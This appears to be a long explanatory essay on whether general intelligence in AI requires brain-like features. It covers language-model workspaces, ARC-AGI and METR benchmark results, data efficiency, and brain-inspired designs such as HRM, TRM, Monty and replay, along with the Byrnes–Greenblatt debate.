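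*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses that Anthropic invited from several outside experts. One is Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind. He reproduced the core results on a different model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and is convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory. He is less sure about some details. On some Qwen prompts, replacing the answer directly worked about as well as replacing the intermediate idea, so those examples may not involve two separate steps. He took no view on whether the comparison with the brain is a good one.

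Dehaene and Naccache do think so, though they helped develop the theory and have an interest in its success. They suggest that a workspace may be a general solution that develops in both brains and machines when they have to combine information flexibly. If so, a workspace may be necessary for general intelligence, but engineers need not build it in. Gurnee and colleagues also consider a narrower explanation, that Claude relies on patterns tied to words because it can act only by producing words. A system that learned mainly from pictures or movement might develop a different kind of workspace.

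### Specialised parts that came from training

Other networks have developed specialised parts that no one planned. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang, Xiao-Jing Wang and colleagues trained one small recurrent network on 20 tasks like those used in studies of animals, such as remembering a direction for a few seconds. Groups of units came to specialise in particular operations, and disabling a group harmed mainly the tasks that needed its operation. The kind of unit the researchers used affected how distinct the groups became.

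In 2022 Katharina Dobs, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues trained networks to recognise both faces and objects. The networks developed largely separate systems for the two tasks, much as the human visual cortex does. The amount of separation varied for other image categories.

Language models show some of the same pattern. In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas, and applied it to 18 models. Disabling the units they identified badly damaged the models' language, while disabling random units did not. Using the same method, they found specialised units for reasoning or social understanding in some models but not others.

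Training can also produce a way of learning from earlier text. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of the attention step that find where the current token appeared earlier and copy what followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". In small models, these heads formed in the same short stretch of training when the models became much better at using earlier text.

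Some brain-like features reported in neural networks have turned out to depend on design choices. In 2018 two groups found that networks trained to track their own position developed units like grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues later trained thousands of such networks and found that most learned the task without developing these units. The units appeared reliably only when the researchers represented position in particular ways.

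These experiments suggest that a few learning procedures could build many specialised parts. They don't show that the parts of the human brain arose this way, since evolution had far longer to wire some of them in advance.

### The same model with and without its earlier reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system copes with something new. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports the results of a strong OpenAI model released in September 2026. The foundation tested the model with two harnesses, which are programs that show a model the game and carry out its moves.

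With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations to fit within Astra's limits.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
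| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns used the same network, so the difference shows how much it gained from access to its own earlier work. It did far better at the lowest effort setting with this access than at maximum effort without it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

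The scores show that a system can get memory from outside the network, not that memory is unimportant. People also keep track of what they are doing from one move to the next, and a player who remembered only a few notes would find the games much harder.

The 99.9 per cent figure spread widely alongside Sol's score of 7.8 per cent, but Sol had used the Standard harness. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the fair comparison is 62.7 per cent with 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

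ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer moves. But Astra, run with the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation regards this as a major advance but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence comparable to a person. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. Outsiders also don't know how much Astra practised on similar games in training, so the games may have been more familiar to it than to the human players.

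### Measuring how long a task AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the horizon, the curve has the form

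chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that *h* is ten hours and β is 0.8. The model would then succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 1 hour and 45 minutes. A ten-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can reliably do a day's work.

By mid-2026 the best models were too good for METR's tasks, and the organisation warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published a new analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement.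 METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A model's time horizon depends a lot on how researchers calculate it. METR (2026) reports that when it changed its tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the individual figures.

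Equal proportional increases in task length may not be equally difficult for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

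Benchmarks may also make AI look better at long tasks than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models can complete only much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, while real projects often have unclear goals and depend on what other people know. The evidence comes from only two companies, and their employees may give AI their hardest problems, so we can't directly compare the length of tasks that models complete there and on benchmarks.

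### Much more text than a child hears

Language models need far more language than people do. The organisers of BabyLM, a research competition that began in 2023, estimated that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many as a 12-year-old has heard.

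In the BabyLM competition, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words. In the first year, the best entries scored higher on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. The tests mainly covered grammar and basic understanding, such as recognising that "the dogs bark" is better English than "the dogs barks". Most attempts to imitate a child's progress from simple to difficult language helped little. In the second year, entries that used more computing power generally did better, and none of the models trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' own example models.

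These results suggest that a model without a brain-like design can learn much of grammar from about as much language as a child encounters. They don't show that the models learned as efficiently as a child, because many entries went over the same text many times. In 2025 the organisers limited entries to ten passes over the text. None of the small models had knowledge nearly as broad as a large model's.

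Counting words also leaves out most of what a child learns from. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much raw data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. But children born blind learn to speak well, so vision cannot account for the whole difference.

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between six months and two years of age, together with what people said at the time. The network learned to match some common words to pictures, choosing the right picture out of four about 62 per cent of the time. A simple learning procedure could begin to learn words from a small part of a child's experience, but speaking a language requires much more than matching words to objects.

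### Learning on the job

A new employee gradually learns how a company works. A language model can read the company's manual and apply it, but its connections are the same after a year of work as on the first day. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing long-term memories.

Companies partly make up for this by letting models save notes and search old conversations. This works well for facts, such as a customer's preferred delivery date. Skills, such as a sense of which problems in an old program are likely to matter, are harder to write down. A model also has to fit its notes into the text it is reading each time. Developers can also retrain a model on records of its work, but training on new material can damage older abilities.

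Long projects make the problem worse because small mistakes accumulate. If a project has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it has a 37 per cent chance of finishing without an error. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, the chance is 90 per cent. People make mistakes too, so much depends on whether a worker notices them and learns from them.

### What borrowed knowledge can explain

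Language models have no hippocampus, hormones or childhood, yet they can do a wide range of intellectual work. This is strong evidence that general ability does not require every feature of a brain.

However, the argument covers fewer features than it appears to. The models have something like a workspace that nobody designed, and they do much better when outside software gives them a memory. The features most likely to be unnecessary are a body, built-in drives, recurrent loops within the network and connections that keep changing. Even these are unnecessary only for tasks the models do well, and long projects may require some of them.

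Critics object that language models get their content from human writing. The people who wrote it needed bodies, drives and memories to find out how to grow wheat or treat an infection, but a model can learn the results without any of these. On this view, language models show what is sufficient to absorb an existing culture, but creating one may require more.

Absorbing a culture is a considerable achievement, since chimpanzees raised in human homes learn very little of ours. People also get most of their knowledge from others, so it would be hard to explain why borrowed knowledge should rule out general intelligence in language models but not in an engineer. A fairer test is whether models can add something new, and there are now several possible examples.

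| Result | What was new | How well outsiders have checked it |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, 2023: a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line | The previous record was 496 | Anyone can check the points by computer |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025: a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications | The comparable earlier method needed 49 | Other mathematicians verified it and found versions that don't need complex numbers |
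| Erdős problem 728, 2026: a proof about dividing factorials | Nobody had published a solution, as far as mathematicians could tell | A proof-checking program accepted the proof |
| Cycle double cover conjecture, 2026: every network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a set of loops that uses each link exactly twice | The problem had been open for decades | OpenAI announced it as a success of its own model, which is not independent confirmation |

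The first two results came from systems in which a language model proposed computer programs and other software tested them. This lets a model try many ideas without having to judge them well. It is still a way of finding something new, and human inventors also rely on trial and error.

It can be difficult to tell whether an answer is new. In October 2025 OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had only found solutions that others had already published. The proof of problem 728 had a better claim to being new, though the mathematician Terence Tao noted that earlier papers contained similar results proved by similar methods.

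An example from biology is also ambiguous. In 2025 Google's "AI co-scientist" suggested that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by using the tails of different viruses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had already reached the same conclusion through years of unpublished experiments. But the system had access to an earlier paper by the group that contained important clues, and Penadés said that it had put together findings already in print. Combining published findings is a useful part of scientific work, but people had done the experiments.

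The mathematical results rule out the strongest version of the objection, that language models can only repeat what people have written. A weaker version is still plausible, because in most of these cases people chose the problem and had already developed the ideas needed to state it, and there was a reliable way to check the answer. METR's finding that models could not design a useful new test suggests that they are weaker at deciding what is worth doing.

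Demis Hassabis has proposed a harder test, in which developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. If it succeeded, it would be hard to argue that the model had borrowed the theory from its training text. Failure would be less informative, because much less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use to train a model. The model would still start with Newton's physics and nineteenth-century geometry, so the test could not show whether machines would have begun to build up a culture without people.

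## Building AI from the brain: what the attempts have shown

Byrnes expects that a machine able to work things out from scratch will learn much as the brain does, whereas language models draw heavily on human writing. In *Foom & Doom 1* he claims that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" still to be discovered, that the human cortex proves it exists, and that language models don't have it. This is the clearest recent form of the argument from evolution, and it includes quantitative claims.

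### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes uses building a company as his test case. Groups of people can start one and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help from any other intelligence. He expects that language models will never do this, however much developers enlarge them, train them or add software around them, but he thinks an AI built on the missing core could.

| Question | Byrnes's guess in June 2025 |
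|---|---|
| How much hardware would training need? | About one gaming graphics card |
| How much research separates the first impressive results from superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything? | 0 to 30 person-years |
| How long would it take to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence? | 0 to 2 years |
| When will the method arrive? | Probably in 5 to 25 years |

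By comparison, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about language models, implies millions of person-years of research over a similar range of ability, much of it done by AI.

Byrnes also says that training would take a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² calculations. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips can do roughly 10¹⁶ a second, so they would need

2 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁶ = 2 million seconds, or 23 days.

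That is close to his guess of a couple of weeks. A single gaming card would take several years, so the two hardware figures are only roughly consistent. Both depend on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he does not defend in the essay.

He expects so little research at the end because he thinks nearly all of the difficulty comes earlier. A language model becomes useful quickly by imitating people, but he thinks imitation can't take it far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at chess and Go, and whatever got it to human level would take it further. He points to deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy and created one together. A language model trained on text without grammar would not invent any. Other kinds of network can develop a simple code, though. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter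 Abbeel trained simulated agents to cooperate, and the agents learned to combine symbols for actions, places and one another.

One objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes concedes that people rarely discover profitable technologies years later than they could have, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize, though the proof may turn out to be elegant. Byrnes's main answer is that the cortex already learns by a method that nobody understands.

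The cortex shows that neuroscientists have something left to discover, but not that the discovery would be new to engineers. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, thinks machine learning has already discovered many of the principles the cortex uses. If he is right, the remaining gap may lie in the brain's inborn drives and rewards, or in how its parts work together.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

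The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Byrnes in the comments on the essay. He expects weaker and less efficient versions of any new method to come first. He thinks somebody with a huge data centre would train a system capable of doing large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

Developers could also combine the new method with imitation of human data. That would make it useful earlier, at a lower level of ability, and spread the gains over a longer time. Byrnes answers that imitation would get in the way. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, and a reflex to repeat him would not help her learn. Greenblatt replies that developers only need some way of getting value from human data, which need not be a reflex, and that people also learn from one another's example. The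 history of Go supports Greenblatt, because the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol learned from both human games and its own play.

Greenblatt also argues that a simple core can take a long time to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developing it took many years of research. Even AlphaZero's rise looks less abrupt when measured against computing power. He estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power improved its play by two to four standard deviations of human Go skill, so going from a skilled player's level to far beyond the best human's would take 30 to 300 times as much. For AI in general, he expects a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. At that rate, the same improvement of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

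The two men also disagree about how complex the brain is. Greenblatt thinks that even the parts that learn look far more complicated than a language model. Another reader suggested that the brain might depend on 20 separate innovations. Evolution keeps only changes that help at the time, so each innovation should have been useful when it evolved, and engineers who found half of them should have a half-capable AI. A third reader pointed out that engineers may find them in a different order than evolution did. Someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece may not have a working engine until the last piece is in place, even though the first steam engines were much simpler.

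Byrnes similarly argues that an incomplete brain-like system would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would be impressed until it was almost finished. This is possible, but his argument requires it to be true across the whole range between current AI and superintelligence. Greenblatt expects a clumsy, expensive early version, which seems more likely because most technologies have had one.

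Byrnes has since added to his argument but has not withdrawn the forecast. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, he asks whether the history of language models supports Greenblatt. He considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests and costs about 600 times less to train. His rough breakdown of the saving is

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (tuning to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600.

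On these figures, better learning methods brought only a fivefold gain in seven years. Byrnes therefore doubts that a new method would need a long series of refinements. A brain-like AI would not rely on collections of human text, and training it would take little compute, so researchers could test ideas quickly. He calls the comparison weak evidence. After readers objected, he raised his estimate of the gain from learning methods since the transformer from 3–5 times to about 10 times.

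In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes discusses training in which models practise problems with checkable answers. He estimates that even if this training takes half of the computing, it may supply only 0.01 per cent of the information a model gains. One reader objected that information is a poor measure of importance, because a complete learning program can fit in 500 lines of code. This objection is especially awkward for Byrnes because, if the core of intelligence is simple, a very small amount of information could be enough to add it.

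In the comments he repeated that language models will never do one kind of "figuring things out". He also admitted that he finds it hard to predict from this what future models will fail at. He is confident that they won't invent technology centuries ahead of ours, but that prediction won't settle the dispute soon.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A working system built on the brain's principles would be better evidence than a forecast. In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a company based in Singapore, announced a system that looked like a strong candidate. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a "brain-inspired architecture" with only 27 million parameters. After training on about 1,000 examples of each kind of problem, the model solved hard Sudoku puzzles, found paths through large mazes and did well on ARC-AGI.

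Each puzzle in the first two versions of ARC-AGI gives a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, works on a puzzle like this.

1. It receives the new grid and a label that identifies the puzzle.
2. A fast module updates its working state several times while a slow module stays fixed.
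3. The slow module updates once, using what the fast one has produced, and the fast module starts again. This is the hierarchy, modelled on brain areas that work at different speeds.
4. After a few such rounds, the network gives an answer. It then starts another attempt from its current state, and may make up to 16 attempts.
5. In training, the network receives a correction after every attempt and not just the last.

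HRM's developers also compared the network with the mouse cortex, where activity in higher areas varies in about 2.25 times as many independent ways as activity in lower ones. In HRM, the same ratio between the slow module and the fast one was about three. The developers took this as a sign that the network had organised itself like a cortex.

ARC Prize published its own tests of HRM on 15 August 2025. HRM scored 32 per cent on the foundation's hidden puzzles, which was lower than its score on the public ones but still remarkable for such a small network. The foundation then changed one component at a time to find out what produced the score.

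- It replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size. The score stayed within about five percentage points of HRM's, although nobody had tuned the transformer for the task.
- It varied the number of attempts. Allowing a second attempt raised the score by 13 points, and eight attempts doubled the score of a single one.
- It trained the network only on the example pairs from the puzzles it would face. The score was 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent when the network also trained on other puzzles.
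- It reduced the number of altered copies of each puzzle, which the developers had made by rotating grids and swapping colours. About 300 copies worked nearly as well as 1,000.

The hierarchy that gave the model its name therefore contributed little, and the repeated attempts mattered much more. The test with fewer puzzles also changes how the score should be interpreted. HRM must train on a puzzle's examples, under that puzzle's label, before it can attempt the puzzle, so it mostly learns each rule separately. Learning rules from so few examples is a real achievement, but it is far from a general ability to reason.

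Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, took the simplification further in *Less is More* (October 2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network. It keeps a current answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to improve the answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. She dropped the biological explanation because the answer and the notes are easy to understand without it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, lists TRM as the winner of the best paper prize.

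| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, public puzzles | 27 million | 40% | 5% |
| HRM, hidden puzzles | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| TRM, public puzzles | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| TRM, hidden puzzles | 7 million | 40% | 6% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, the comparison in HRM's paper | Not published | 35% | 3% |

The gap was wider on the hardest Sudoku puzzles, where TRM scored 87 per cent and HRM scored 55 per cent. So a network with a quarter of the parameters and no hierarchy did better on all of these tests. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also attributes HRM's results mainly to recurrence, the repeated use of the same network.

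Recurrence is itself a feature of brains, so HRM's developers were partly right. Their result shows that looping can replace a great many parameters on puzzles like these. It saves much less computing, as *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. On Sudoku, TRM runs its two layers seven times in each of three rounds, for up to 16 attempts, which comes to

2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layers

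for one answer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, though each is vastly larger. Nor did loops inside the network prove necessary for high scores. By December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached about 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, with a loop that ran through its own written reasoning.

### Columns, spikes and replay

The Thousand Brains Project, which Jeff Hawkins started at his company Numenta, takes Mountcastle's idea of a repeated cortical unit literally. Its system, Monty, consists of units that each learn a complete three-dimensional model of an object by moving a sensor over it. When several units sense the same object, they vote on what it is.

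In 2025 Niels Leadholm, Viviane Clay and colleagues tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. Monty learned them one after another without losing the earlier ones, while a vision transformer trained from scratch on the same objects forgot most of what it had learned. Monty also needed tens of thousands of times fewer calculations than the transformer. But recognising 77 objects is a small task, and Monty is given its sensor's exact position, which a camera in a real kitchen would not supply.

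Spiking networks imitate the way neurons communicate. A unit in an ordinary network passes on a number at every step, while a spiking unit stays silent until its input crosses a threshold and then sends a brief pulse. Silent units use little energy on suitable chips. In 2012, Chris Eliasmith's group built an early showpiece called Spaun, a simulation of 2.5 million neurons that took images of digits as input and drew its answers with a simulated arm. According to Conscious Entities (2012), a blog on the philosophy of mind, Spaun could do eight tasks but couldn't learn a new one by itself.

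Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released a much more capable model, SpikingBrain, in 2025. They made it by converting an existing Qwen language model into a partly spiking one, which scored about nine tenths as high as the original on tests. They reported that it started to answer more than 100 times sooner when given a text of four million tokens. That speed comes from a form of attention that needs less computation, not from the spikes. The spikes left about 69 per cent of the signals silent, which should save energy, but the researchers estimated the saving rather than measuring it on a chip designed for spikes.

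Memory research has had the most influence on AI. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them, often during sleep, so that the cortex can absorb them slowly without losing older knowledge. Artificial neural networks also tend to lose older knowledge as they learn.

DeepMind's program for Atari video games, published in 2015, stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them. Its developers cited replay in the hippocampus as an inspiration. When they tested the program without replay, its average score at the game *Breakout* fell from 317 to 10. Few features borrowed from the brain have had such a large and clearly measured effect. But replay also had a history in engineering, where Long-Ji Lin had used it in 1992 to get more learning out of each experience.

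In 2020 Gido van de Ven and colleagues developed a version closer to the biology, in which a network generates its own rough reconstructions of earlier experience. Google's Hope (2025) has parts that update at different speeds, another idea from memory research. The table gives each design's main result.

| Design | Feature borrowed | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty | Repeated units that each model an object | Kept what it knew while learning 77 objects in turn | A vision transformer forgot most earlier objects |
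| SpikingBrain | Brief pulses | Over 100 times faster to start answering on very long texts | The original Qwen model, which scored higher on tests |
| Van de Ven's replay network | Replay of reconstructed memories | About 34% on 100 kinds of picture, learned ten kinds at a time | About 8% with no protection, about 50% when trained on all 100 together |
| Hope | Memory at several speeds | About 57% on average across language and reasoning tests | About 52% for a transformer of the same size |

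These baselines are weaker than they look. Two years later, van de Ven's group found that a network could reach about 38 per cent on the same pictures just by storing some old ones and mixing them into later training. Reconstruction is still useful where privacy or limited space rules out storage. Hope's advantage over Titans, Google's previous design with a long-term memory, was less than half a point. Hope also had only 1.3 billion parameters, so it may not keep its lead at the size of a commercial model.

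### The dispute over neuroscience as a guide

In 2023 Zador and 26 colleagues, among them LeCun, Hawkins and Marblestone, argued for much more investment in brain-inspired AI, which they call NeuroAI. They credit the ideas behind modern AI, beginning with the artificial neuron, to researchers who wanted to understand brains. Convolutional networks, which look for the same pattern all over an image, follow a design that Kunihiko Fukushima based on studies of the cat's visual cortex. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of experiments on how animals learn from reward.

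Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave as capably as a real one of its species. A mouse or a beaver copes with surprises that would stop most robots. They also point to the brain's low energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years, while training GPT-3 took well over 1,000. This comparison slightly overstates the brain's advantage, because millions of people can use one trained model, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning.

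Their history is accurate, but most of the examples are more than 40 years old. The transformer came out of work on machine translation, and its design draws little on recent neuroscience. One could reply that engineers have used up the easy ideas and that neuroscientists now have far better tools for finding others.

Marblestone was more specific in his 2025 conversation with Patel. He thinks AI researchers have concentrated on architectures and learning rules and neglected the objectives they train systems on. A language model has one main objective in its first stage of training, but evolution may have given the brain many, some of which switch on only at a certain age or apply only to certain areas. He also suggested that the cortex can predict any of its signals from any of the others, not just what comes next. These ideas would explain how a uniform cortex could learn so much from so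 little, but nobody has yet built a system that shows they would let a machine do the same.

Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the usual argument on the other side. He looks back over 70 years of AI and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their systems, which helped at first. Then search and learning, general methods that could use more computing power, overtook those systems. Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants researchers to build in only the methods that can discover such contents.

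Sutton told Patel that he disagrees with the many people who have read the essay as support for ever larger language models. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake models that depend on human knowledge, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. He and Byrnes reach similar conclusions about language models, although Sutton does not call for reverse-engineering the cortex.

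The essay is also a weaker objection to neuroscience than it first appears. Most of Sutton's examples are of people building their knowledge of chess positions or the human vocal tract into their systems. A learning rule taken from the brain is a general method, and more computing power could make it more useful. The lesson does apply to designs that add a hierarchy because brains seem to have one, and HRM is a fairly good example.

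### Possible, useful or required

People who appeal to the brain in this dispute may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence: that the brain proves a general learner is possible, that it is a good place to look for ideas, or that a machine must share its features.

The brain proves that a physical system can become a scientist on 20 watts and a few decades of experience, and no result from HRM or Monty could weaken that proof. But the brain's example doesn't show how long engineers would take to find the method, or whether the method would run well on their chips, so Byrnes's figures need other evidence.

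These attempts also support looking to the brain for ideas, at least at a coarse level. Replay and convolution made large, measurable differences, and so did loops in HRM, though its developers had expected the hierarchy to matter. In all three cases engineers kept a simple version and dropped most of the biology. Resemblance to the brain was therefore a good reason to try a feature, but only a test with the feature removed could show whether it helped.

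None of these experiments shows that a machine must have a particular feature of the brain. To show that, researchers would have to find a task on which every design without the feature fails, including designs that do the feature's job in another way. TRM is direct evidence that these puzzles don't require HRM's hierarchy. Continual learning is a better candidate for such a task, because people do it easily and machines still do it badly. But a network with a plain store of old pictures did slightly better at it than one that reconstructed its memories as the hippocampus might.
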